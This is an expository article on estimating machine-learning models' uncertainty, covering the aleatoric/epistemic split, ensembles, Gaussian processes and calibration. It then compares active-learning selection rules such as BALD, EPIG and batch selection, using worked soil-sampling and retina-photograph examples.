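# Using Uncertainty Estimates to Choose New Training Data and to Detect Anomalies and Rare Events

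## What a model's uncertainty is and how it is estimated

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how reliable each output of a model is. For example, a model might compute the probability of eye disease from a photograph of the retina. An uncertainty estimate adds a second number, which is higher when the training data give less support for that probability. This number has three main uses. First, if a hospital has 100,000 undiagnosed photographs and can pay a specialist to examine only 500, the estimate helps to pick the 500 that would improve the model most. Second, once the model is in service, staff can treat a high value as a warning that a photograph came from an unfamiliar type of camera, or that someone altered it to force a wrong diagnosis. Third, researchers can use high values to find cases of a disease so rare that the training data held only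 two or three examples.

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons why the predicted probability of disease does not reliably measure the model's uncertainty. First, training pushes a network towards accurate answers but does not ensure that an output of 99.9% is right more often than an output of 95%. Second, the probabilities must add up to one across the available classes. A network that reads handwritten zip codes has to divide 100% among the ten digits even if a squashed insect covers the page, because it has no output for "none of the above".

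### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually split the uncertainty of an output into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if one knew the true process that generates the data. It comes from sensor noise and from conflicting labels, as when two specialists read the same blurred photograph differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traces it to an architecture that does not suit the task, parameters that the training data do not fully determine, and inputs from a different distribution than the training data.

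Dietterich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove, given the same measured features and the same labelling process, and aleatoric uncertainty as everything else. The split depends on which features are measured, as Henning (2026) shows with a coin toss in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone who records nothing about the throw can do no better than 50/50 however many tosses they watch, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If they measure how the coin leaves the hand, predicting the result becomes a mechanics problem that data can solve, and the uncertainty is epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes that more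 data always removes epistemic uncertainty, but Dietterich's working definition is enough to follow how the estimates work.

This distinction matters when buying labels, because labeling a photograph too blurred to diagnose reliably costs as much as labeling any other but barely improves the model.

### The entropy decomposition

For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ it is

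$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

measured in bits. A 50/50 output has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two classes allow. An output of 99/1 has about 0.08 bits, and complete certainty has none.

The entropy of one output cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. That takes several plausible models, all compatible with the training data. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of such a model and $p_\theta$ for its prediction. Then

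$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of their individual predictions. The difference is the mutual information between the output $y$ and the parameters. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes it as the amount by which knowing the right hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the output. It is zero when all the hypotheses agree.

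An example with an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task, makes the formula concrete. On input A, every member gives the positive class a probability of 50%. On input B, half of the members give it 99% and the other half 1%. The average prediction is 50% both times, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit both times. On A, however, each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, which leaves a mutual information of 1 − 1 = 0. On B, each member's entropy is

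$$-0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08,$$

which leaves about 0.92 bits. A label for A amounts to the result of one coin toss. A label for B would count heavily against half of the ensemble. Ranking by total entropy puts A and B level and, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, directs part of the labelling effort to inputs that are merely noisy.

When a model predicts a number instead of a class, variance can replace entropy. If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ is the aleatoric part and the variance of the $\mu_m$ across members is the epistemic part.

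The arithmetic of the entropy split limits which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a finite ensemble can produce. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out these combinations for $N$ members and finds an unreachable region where aleatoric uncertainty is low. Suppose there are two members and two classes, and one member gives the first class 100% while the other gives it 99%. The average is 99.5%, with an entropy of about 0.045 bits, of which 0.040 counts as aleatoric and 0.005 as epistemic. That epistemic share, 11%, is the largest that any pair of predictions with the same total can give. So when the members are very confident, the formula counts most of the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric, whether or not the data were noisy. Adding members eases the limit. If nine members give 100%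 and a tenth gives 99%, the epistemic share is 29%.

The effect also appears in trained networks. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, and the aleatoric term often identified unfamiliar images better than the epistemic term, which one would expect to be better suited to the task. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites further objections, including that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance and that existing estimators perform near-randomly once aleatoric uncertainty is more than trivial. Mutual information remains the standard epistemic measure, but a small value from a large, confident network is weak evidence that more data would not help.

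### How the estimates are made

The decomposition requires a set of plausible models, and the methods below differ mainly in how they obtain that set. The exception is the Gaussian process, which gives a variance directly from a formula.

**Gaussian processes.** A Gaussian process gives every prediction a mean and a variance, computed from the similarity of inputs. The user first picks a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common one is $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 / 2\ell^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 once their distance exceeds the length scale $\ell$. The remaining steps, which Dietterich sets out, are mechanical. Compute the kernel for every pair of the $n$ training inputs, arrange the results in an $n \times n$ matrix, and add the noise variance along the diagonal to get $K$. Compute the kernel between the new input and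 each training input to get a vector $k_q$. With $\mathbf{y}$ for the training labels, the prediction is then

$$\text{mean} = k_q^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - k_q^\top K^{-1}k_q.$$

With a single noise-free training point, the variance is $1-k^2$, which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 one length scale away, and nearly 1 far away. This is the epistemic variance, and adding the noise variance gives the total. The labels affect the mean but not the variance, so once the kernel is fixed, we can compute how much a new label would shrink the variance before obtaining it.

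The exact method must invert $K$, which takes time that grows with the cube of $n$, so it suits thousands of examples better than millions. Larger applications summarise the training set with a limited number of learned reference points, called inducing points, and measure similarity between features extracted by a neural network. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, an NVIDIA study, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,024 inducing points per output for surrogate models, which are trained to approximate slow engineering simulations quickly. They warn that if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as training inputs, the Gaussian process measures no distance between them and the variance stays low.

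An **ensemble** consists of $M$ copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights. The spread of their outputs on a new input is the uncertainty estimate. The outputs should agree where training data were plentiful and can differ where data were sparse. Dietterich also describes bagging, a variant in which each member trains on its own random resample of the data. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard. They attribute this success to separate training runs reaching distinct solutions, whereas methods that need less computation explore small variations on one solution. An ensemble requires $M$ times the training, storage and prediction work of a single network. Five members are common, with diminishing returns beyond that. The members can also agree on a wrong output, and Rudner and Toner point out that nobody can verify for a given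 input that they have not all made the same mistake.

**Dropout at prediction time.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, so that accuracy does not depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off for prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The same input passes through the network $S$ times, each time with different units missing, and the spread of the $S$ outputs is the uncertainty estimate. Training takes little more computation than usual, but each prediction takes $S$ times as much. Tangsali and colleagues used 20 passes on their car data, and Dietterich suggests 50 as an example. Because all the thinned networks come from one trained network and closely resemble one another, the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially for inputs far from the training data. The size of the estimate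 also depends on the dropout rate.

**Sampling from a posterior.** A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ before any data come in. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which concentrates on weights that fit the training data $D$. A prediction averages over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

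Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners draw sample weight settings from the posterior, predict with each, and treat the predictions like those of an ensemble. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw the samples by a long random walk through the space of weights, designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, run on the full data set, is the reference against which researchers check methods that need less computation. One of these, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds carefully sized noise to ordinary training steps. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically an independent bell curve for each weight. This doubles the number of parameters, and the simpler distribution tends to cover only one of the many solutions that fit the data. In the benchmarks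 that Gillis and Trappenberg review, Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than plain ensembles, despite their stronger theoretical basis.

In units of one ordinary network, the costs compare as follows. The figures for the neural methods come from Gillis and Trappenberg.

| Method | Training | One prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process on network features | one run, with more to fit | one evaluation | needs features that preserve distance |
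| Deep ensemble | $M\times$ | $M\times$ | members can share an error |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $1\times$ | $S\times$ | stays close to one solution |
| Bayesian network, variational | about $2\times$ | $S\times$ | stays close to one solution |
| Bayesian network, Markov chain | high | $S\times$ | sensitive to the sampler's settings |

Using few samples also makes the uncertainty estimate noisy. Under idealised assumptions, Tangsali and colleagues put the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $S$ samples at about $1/\sqrt{2(S-1)}$, or 16% for 20 dropout passes and 35% for a five-member ensemble. Two inputs whose ensemble spreads differ by a tenth are therefore hard to rank with confidence.

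### Calibration and what rescaling leaves alone

Calibration is the agreement between predicted uncertainty and observed error. If a retina model is calibrated, about eight of every ten photographs to which it assigns an 80% probability of disease show a diseased eye. For numerical predictions, 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. A classifier's calibration can be checked by grouping its predictions by probability and comparing each group's average probability with the observed frequency.

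Poor calibration often has a cheap remedy. Set aside some cases with known answers, compare the errors $e_i$ with the stated standard deviations $\sigma_i$, and multiply every future $\sigma$ by

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

This scaling corrects only the average size of the estimates. Suppose two cases have stated uncertainties of 2 and 4 but errors of 8 and 1. The formula gives $s \approx 2.8$, and the new uncertainties are 5.7 and 11.3. They now match the errors on average, but the case with the smaller error still has the larger uncertainty. Multiplying all the uncertainties by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so anyone who sends the most uncertain cases for labelling will send the same cases as before.

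Tangsali and colleagues tested whether such a correction still works on car shapes it was not fitted to. They trained surrogates on 3,252 fastback designs, whose roofs slope down to the tail, to predict the air pressure and friction on the car's surface. They compared a Gaussian process, a five-member ensemble and a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its own dropout rates. They fitted the scale factors on 100 further fastbacks, then applied them unchanged to new fastbacks, notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and estate cars. The table gives the share of true values that fell inside the nominal 95% intervals.

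| Method | Scale factors | Fastback, raw | Fastback, rescaled | Notchback, rescaled | Estate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.19–1.40 | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.62–5.01 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 2.61–3.44 | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

After scaling, all three methods were almost perfectly calibrated on the body shape used to set the scale factors. On the other two shapes, the ensemble stayed well calibrated, dropout became slightly worse, and the Gaussian process worsened most, although it had needed the least correction. The Gaussian process's good score before scaling had little to do with epistemic uncertainty, because its epistemic standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total. It was the only method with an extra term for the errors that the surrogate makes even on familiar designs.

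The uncertainties also grew too slowly as the cars became less familiar. From fastbacks to estates, the ensemble's pressure error rose by 35% but its predicted uncertainty by only 11%. For the Gaussian process, the error rose by 24% and the uncertainty by 4%. Rescaling by $s$ can't correct this, because it multiplies the uncertainty for both shapes by the same factor and leaves the percentage increase unchanged. The consequences were larger in the same study's test on aircraft wing sections, at angles to the airflow beyond the range used for fitting. After rescaling, the typical error there was 2.0 times the predicted standard deviation for dropout and 4.7 times for the Gaussian process.

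Uncertainty estimates can rank errors usefully even when their size is wrong, and the reverse also happens. Dropout had the worst intervals on the cars before rescaling, but its uncertainties had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the actual errors at different points on a fastback's surface, which makes them usable for finding trouble spots. In the study's simulated car crashes, rescaling brought the Gaussian process's intervals close to their nominal coverage at the measuring points in the passenger area. However, two of the seven test crashes had errors 3.5 times as large as the other five, and the estimated uncertainty for those two was no higher than for the rest, before or after rescaling. Seven runs are few, but an engineer using that estimate to choose new crash simulations would have had no reason to start with the two that had the largest errors.

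### The active-learning loop

Active learning repeatedly uses the current model's uncertainty estimates to choose which data to label next. In its most common form, it starts with a small labelled set and a large pool $U$ of unlabelled candidates. The practitioner trains the model on the labelled set and computes a score $a(x)$, known as the selection rule or acquisition function, for every candidate $x$ in the pool. The mutual information from the entropy decomposition is one such score. The practitioner then sends the highest-scoring candidate, or a batch of high scorers, to a labeller, such as a medical specialist or a simulation program that takes a day per answer. The practitioner adds the newly labelled examples to the training set, updates the model, and scores the pool again, since the old scores no longer apply. The loop ends when the labelling budget runs out or the error is low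 enough.

Even when a model's uncertainty matches its error well, choosing new training data by uncertainty is not guaranteed to improve the model much. The model may be badly wrong on inputs unlike any others it will be used on, and labels for those would do little for its accuracy elsewhere. Tangsali and colleagues recommend judging a selection rule by how far the prediction error falls after the new simulations are added, but they did not run that test. In a simpler test, they sent the most uncertain predictions back to the full simulation program for checking. The error among the remaining predictions fell, though they describe the improvement as modest.

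The loop can also run inside a simulation that a surrogate model advances one step at a time. After each step, the program compares the uncertainty of the prediction with a threshold. If the uncertainty is below the threshold, the simulation continues. If it is above, the program pauses the simulation, runs the compute-intensive calculation for the current state, adds the result to the training data, updates the surrogate and resumes. This approach needs no pool prepared in advance, because the candidates are the states that the simulation reaches.

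Picking 500 candidates from a pool requires only that the uncertainties rank them correctly, so rescaling makes no difference. A threshold in physical units also requires the uncertainties to be the right size. Dropout's raw uncertainties on the fastbacks were about four times too small, so a threshold applied to them directly would have accepted many predictions with errors above the tolerated level. Fitting a scale factor beforehand solves this only while the simulation stays in states like those used to fit it, and a long run may well leave them.

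## Which new observation would reduce output uncertainty most

Selection rules differ in what they count as a useful label, and two sensible rules can rank the same candidates in opposite orders. Suppose a Gaussian process maps soil contamination across a district, and the council needs the level at one spot, where it plans to build a school. It can pay for one more soil sample. Candidate A is in a distant quarry and candidate B is in the field next to the school. The noise in a laboratory measurement has variance 1, and the model currently has these uncertainties:

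| Place | Variance | Covariance with the school site |
|---|---|---|
| School site (target) | 1 | – |
| A, quarry | 9 | 0.5 |
| B, field | 1 | 0.8 |

The covariance says how strongly the model expects two places to vary together. In a Gaussian process, measuring a candidate with variance $v$ and covariance $c$ lowers the target's variance by $c^2/(v+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance:

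$$\text{A: } \frac{0.5^2}{9+1} = 0.025, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.8^2}{1+1} = 0.32.$$

A sample from the field (B) would reduce the variance at the school from 1 to 0.68, while one from the quarry (A) would reduce it only to 0.975. The council should therefore buy B, although two of the five best-known selection rules would lead it to buy A.

### Highest entropy

The simplest rule picks the candidate whose label the model finds hardest to predict:

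$$a(x) = H[p(y \mid x, D)].$$

The rule needs only one predictive distribution per candidate. For a Gaussian prediction, the entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(2\pi e\,(v+\sigma^2)\big)$, which gives 2.57 nats for A and 1.77 for B, so the rule selects the quarry. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

The rule's best-known fault is that it tends to select noisy inputs, such as the coin toss described earlier. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out that the rule came from regression problems where every measurement is equally noisy, so the noise adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the ranking. In classification, the noise varies from input to input. The rule did badly on an artificial data set with a block of randomly labelled points along the class boundary.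 On many real data sets it did about as well as rules that discount noise, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that those sets contain little noise.

If a model outputs only a single distribution per input, there is no way to subtract the noise afterwards. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proves this for a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, since every split of $s^2$ into ignorance and noise gives the same predictions. A total variance of 10 could be 9 parts ignorance and 1 part noise, as in the quarry, or the reverse. The paper studies prior-fitted networks, which train on many synthetic data sets and then predict on a new data set in a single pass. Because a program generates the synthetic data, it can also supply the noise-free value and the noise level, and the network can learn to predict each separately. Using only the ignorance part to choose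 experiments helped most in tuning the settings of other learning algorithms and helped less on synthetic optimisation problems.

### Information about the parameters

Houlsby and colleagues proposed to choose the label that should reveal most about the model's parameters $\theta$. They called the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It has two equivalent forms:

$$a(x) = H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[\theta \mid D, x, y] = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta].$$

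The first form expresses the aim, which is to shrink the posterior as much as possible on average, but it is nearly useless for computation. With it, a hospital with 100,000 photographs and two possible diagnoses would have to update the posterior 200,000 times to choose one photograph, each time estimating the entropy of a distribution over a huge number of parameters. The second form needs only one posterior and the entropies of labels. It is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition, which is why the name includes "disagreement".

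In experiments with Gaussian process classifiers, BALD was the best or among the best of nine methods on every data set. The closest competitor needed a median of 1.4 more labels to reach 97.5% of the performance achievable with the whole pool. It also used far more computing time and had access to the test inputs. BALD sometimes did poorly on its first few labels, when the model's fixed settings suited the data badly, and Houlsby and colleagues suggest choosing the first few points to label at random.

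For a Gaussian, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+v/\sigma^2)$, which is 1.15 nats for A and 0.35 for B. So BALD, which accounts for noise correctly, also selects the quarry. A sample from there would provide more information about the district, but very little of that information concerns the school.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gap between information about the parameters and information about the predictions has no upper limit. Its example is a Gaussian process whose predictions matter only between 0 and 1, with observations at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. With $M = 10$, the ten observations are so far apart that each adds 0.35 nats of information about the parameters, 3.5 in total. The kernel's similarity between the nearest observation and the edge of the interval is about $10^{-35}$, so the predictions in the interval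 stay almost unchanged. As $M$ grows, the information about the parameters goes to infinity and the information about the predictions goes to zero.

This matters most in large, unsorted pools. In a simulated task with two-dimensional inputs, Bickford Smith and colleagues enlarged the pool while keeping the source of the inputs fixed. Accuracy with BALD fell, because a larger pool contains more unusual inputs and BALD tends to select them. With 100,000 candidates, it did much worse than random selection. They also cite work by Karamcheti and colleagues in which BALD did no better than random selection at answering questions about pictures until the pool was heavily curated. Filtering out unusual inputs beforehand requires knowing which ones are irrelevant, since an unusual input can share features with common ones, and its label may then help predict theirs.

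### Expected variance reduction

Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, started from the error of the predictions instead of the parameters. They split the expected squared error at an input into three terms: noise in the outcome, squared bias (the error that would remain if one averaged the model over many training sets) and variance (how much the prediction would change from one training set to another). Choosing data cannot affect the noise. They assume the bias is negligible, which leaves the variance as the thing to reduce:

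$$a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, D) - \operatorname{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, D, (x,y))\big].$$

Here $x_*$ is an input on which the model will be used and $y_*$ is its label. In practice, one draws a set of reference inputs, computes how much labeling the candidate would reduce the variance at each, and averages the reductions. In our example the school is the only reference input, so the scores are the 0.025 and 0.32 already calculated, and the rule picks B.

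The method's main weakness is its assumption about bias. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, a few dozen points are enough to fix the line precisely. The variance is then close to zero everywhere, so by this rule no new point would help much, even though the predictions are wrong. The amount of computation depends heavily on the model. Cohn and colleagues had closed formulas for mixtures of Gaussians and for locally weighted regression. For a neural network, they needed several approximations, and they had to invert a matrix with one row and column per weight and retrain after every new example. For a network with a million weights, which is small by present standards, that matrix has a trillion entries.

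### Information about the predictions that matter

Variance is an awkward measure for class labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues keep the focus on target inputs but return to information. Their rule, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), scores a candidate by how much its label should reveal about the label of a randomly drawn target:

$$a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*, D)\big].$$

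*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to MacKay, who called it the mean marginal information gain in 1992.

EPIG can be computed from an ensemble. Suppose half of the members give a candidate photograph a 99% probability of disease and the other half give it 1%, and each member gives a target photograph the same probability as it gives the candidate. Averaged over the ensemble, the two photographs get the same label with probability 98% and different labels with probability 2%. If the labels were unrelated, each figure would be 50%. The mutual information between the two labels is 0.86 bits, out of the 0.92 bits that the candidate's label carries about which ensemble member is correct, which is its BALD score. For a second target on which all members agree, the mutual information is zero. If half of the targets are of each kind, the candidate's EPIG score is the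 average, 0.43 bits. An unusual photograph that splits the ensemble just as sharply, but in a way unrelated to the members' disagreements about the targets, would have the same BALD score and an EPIG score near zero.

For the soil samples, EPIG is 0.006 nats for A and 0.087 for B, including the noise in the target's own measurement. EPIG therefore favors B, as variance reduction does, but the two criteria can disagree when there are several targets. For example, if the noise is small, cutting one target's variance from 100 to 50 gains as much information as cutting another's from 1 to 0.5, but the first cut reduces variance by 100 times as much.

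EPIG takes more computation than BALD in classification, because the work grows with the number of sampled targets times the number of sampled models. It also requires some idea of the inputs the model will be used on. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe several ways to get these target inputs. One can draw them from the pool itself, or use inputs that nobody is allowed to label, such as confidential patient records, and label only other inputs. If only the class proportions are known, one can reweight the pool to match them. EPIG matched or beat BALD on three standard data sets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings), with both random forests and neural networks. On images of handwritten digits, its lead was largest when most of the pool was irrelevant.

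### Expected error reduction

Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning Through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, proposed the most literal approach, which is to try out every possible label and see how good the resulting model would be. For each candidate $x$ and each label $y$ it might receive, one adds the pair to the training data, retrains the model, and estimates the new model's average loss $\ell$ over the pool $U$. The rule picks the candidate with the smallest expected loss:

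$$\min_x \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{x' \in U} \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_{x,y}(\cdot \mid x')}\big[\ell\big(p_{x,y}(\cdot \mid x'),\, y'\big)\big],$$

where $p_{x,y}$ is the model retrained with the hypothetical pair. On two real data sets this sometimes reached high accuracy with a quarter of the labels that competing methods needed.

Choosing the hospital's first photograph again takes 200,000 updates, and here each update means training a model. Roy and McCallum therefore used sampling, along with models that can learn from one added example with little computation. EPIG measures nearly the same thing without retraining. For classification it equals, up to a constant, the negative of the expected future log loss, and it forms each hypothetical model by giving more weight to the ensemble members that predicted the hypothetical label. A newer way to avoid retraining is to use a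 tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that reads a table of labelled examples as part of its input. *When, Where, How* (2026) computes EPIG by adding each candidate with each possible label to that table and observing how the prediction for the target changes, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Roy and McCallum's formula uses the model's own estimate of the loss, since the true labels of the pool are unknown. If the model is overconfident, its estimated future error is low whichever candidate is labeled, so the candidates' scores differ little. EPIG also depends on the model's own estimates, because its mutual information is computed from the current models.

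### One expression behind several rules

Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, published in April, derive several of these rules from a single expression. Let $z$ be the unknown quantity that someone cares about, $b$ an action they will take once the label is in (often simply a prediction of $z$), and $\ell(z,b)$ the loss if they take that action and the truth is $z$. The best candidate minimises

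$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\Big[\min_{b}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid D, x, y)}\big[\ell(z,b)\big]\Big].$$

The inner part of the expression is the expected loss of the best action after Bayes' rule has updated the beliefs about $z$ using a possible label $y$. This loss measures the remaining uncertainty. The outer part averages it over the labels that might come back. The choice of $z$ and the loss function determines the rule.

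| Quantity of interest $z$ | Loss | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| the model's parameters | log loss | BALD |
| the label of a random target input | log loss | EPIG |
| the label of a random target input | squared error | expected variance reduction |
| the candidate's own label | log loss | highest entropy |

The last row holds because observing a label removes all uncertainty about it, so the expected reduction is the label's full entropy. Highest entropy is therefore the right rule for someone who only wants to know the labels they are about to collect. The variance rule in the table is a Bayesian version of Cohn and colleagues' rule. Roy and McCallum's rule has the same general form but uses a retrained model in place of the expression's exact Bayesian update.

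For an arbitrary loss, the expression is impractical because each term in the average over labels requires a search for the best action. Huang and colleagues show that no search is needed for weighted Bregman divergences, a broad family of losses for which the best action is always a weighted average under the current beliefs. The family includes squared error, log loss, and versions that multiply the loss by a weight depending on the true value. The weighted versions suit users who need the model to be most accurate where the output is high. Rules that search for extreme outcomes build on a similar preference.

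One experiment tested what happens when the rule for choosing points does not match the loss. A Gaussian process learned a one-dimensional curve from 3 starting points and 25 chosen ones, with results averaged over 25 runs. The weighted loss counted errors exponentially more where the curve was high.

| Rule | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.92 | 343 |
| Variance reduction | 0.34 | 107 |
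| Weighted variance reduction | 1.59 | 72 |

Each rule achieved the lowest loss on the measure it was designed for. The weighted rule chose mostly points at the peaks, and it gave a worse ordinary squared error than random choice. The same pattern appeared on three small real regression data sets and on three classification problems in which errors on two of the classes counted fifty times as much as errors on the others. When the loss penalized overestimates of house prices much more than underestimates, choosing data by the wrong rule often made the final loss about ten times as large. These are modest problems with well-behaved models, but the direction of the effect follows from the mathematics.

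The quantity of interest can also be a decision. A doctor choosing among three treatments for a new patient doesn't need a more exact forecast if it wouldn't change which treatment is best. In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) modify an existing rule that picks the label expected to give the most information about which decision is best. Their rule instead seeks information about which decision has the best worst-case outcome when some inputs, such as a cholesterol reading, may be off by up to a fixed amount. On a synthetic problem with three decisions, it gave the best average and worst-case outcomes of the six methods compared. The user has to specify which inputs may vary and by how much, and a range that is too narrow makes decisions look safer than they are.

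### From one label to many

All of these rules evaluate only the next label. Planning the entire sequence would be better in principle, but Houlsby and colleagues note that finding the best set of labels is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves it efficiently for large pools. The usual approximation is to choose the best next label and repeat. Houlsby and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that this can come close to the optimum.

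The theory does not cover a model that starts with an error its own choice of data never reveals. A set of tutorial slides titled *active learning* gives an example with four groups of points that hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. A learner labels a few points at random, fits a boundary, and then repeatedly requests the label of the point closest to the current boundary. Even with unlimited labels, it settles on a classifier with 5% error when 2.5% is achievable. The labeled points concentrate around the first boundary, so the training set stops resembling the data. According to the slides, this problem occurs in practice, and it also affects learners that choose the point most likely to reduce overall uncertainty.

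A hospital will not call in a specialist 500 times to look at one photograph each time, so it wants to send all 500 together. Choosing the 500 photographs with the highest scores can select many near-duplicates, because each photograph is scored as if it were the only one being chosen, and near-duplicates have nearly identical scores.

In the soil example, adding up separate scores overstates how much the samples tell us together. Suppose the council can now afford two samples and chooses them by their individual BALD scores. The quarry has a second sampling point, A′, whose contamination is practically the same as A's, while the values in the quarry and the field are unrelated. A and A′ score 1.15 nats each and B scores 0.35, so the council picks both quarry points. Together they give $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+2\times 9) = 1.47$ nats instead of 2.30, because the second sample only helps to average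 out the noise in the first. A and B would give 1.50. Ten quarry samples would have scores totalling 11.5 nats but would together give 2.26.

The remedy is to score the batch as a whole, by the mutual information between all its labels jointly and the parameters:

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_k; \theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_k, D).$$

When a batch is scored jointly, a label that repeats another adds little to the score. There are too many possible batches to score them all, so BatchBALD, which Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal named in 2019, builds the batch greedily, each time adding the candidate that raises the joint score most. Even the joint score becomes hard to compute for classes, since ten photographs with ten possible labels each have ten billion combinations of labels. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) replaces the strict ranking with a random draw that favours high scores. This stochastic selection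 spreads the batch out with almost no extra computation, but it does not detect duplicates.

*Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) examines fast approximations of these scores, some of which bring the problem back. A common one for BALD adds up the candidates' individual contributions, so it counts duplicates in full. The corresponding approximation for EPIG does not add up contributions this way, so it does not necessarily have the same problem.

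### When more of the same data cannot help

A selection rule can only choose observations that are in the pool. In June 2026, Robin Young used this limit in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* to argue against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In his counterexample, the input is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All training data come from input 0, where the labels are fair coin tosses independent of the hidden bit. The task is to predict the label at input 1, which equals the hidden bit.

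The model's uncertainty about that label is one bit. The entropy decomposition counts all of it as epistemic because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. A million more labels from input 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single label from input 1 would remove it. Young concludes that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) and its standard definition (what more training data would remove) cannot both be right, since they classify the same bit differently.

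The result also holds when labels are noisy. If labels at input 1 match the hidden bit only 90% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats, and data from input 0 never change it. Ten labels from input 1 bring it below 0.0061 nats. Young also lets a small fraction of the ordinary data come from input 1. When that fraction is one in a thousand, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 780 examples. The problem can therefore appear even when the data include a region, if that region is rare compared with the size of the sample.

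Young therefore divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty and two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. More data from the same source removes *sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty, but removing *mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty requires data from a different source. A single epistemic number doesn't distinguish the two, so it can't show whether to collect more data from the same source or to use a different one. Calibration checks don't distinguish them either, because a model that always answers 50% at input 1 is right about half the time and passes.

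Young argues that defending the definition by reading "reducible" as "reducible by some data or other" concedes his point, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one can collect, as in the three-way division. He adds that researchers follow the literal reading in practice, even if they say they don't mean it literally. Active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source, papers validate their estimates by showing that they shrink as the data set grows, and at least one popular estimator has the shrinkage built into its formula.

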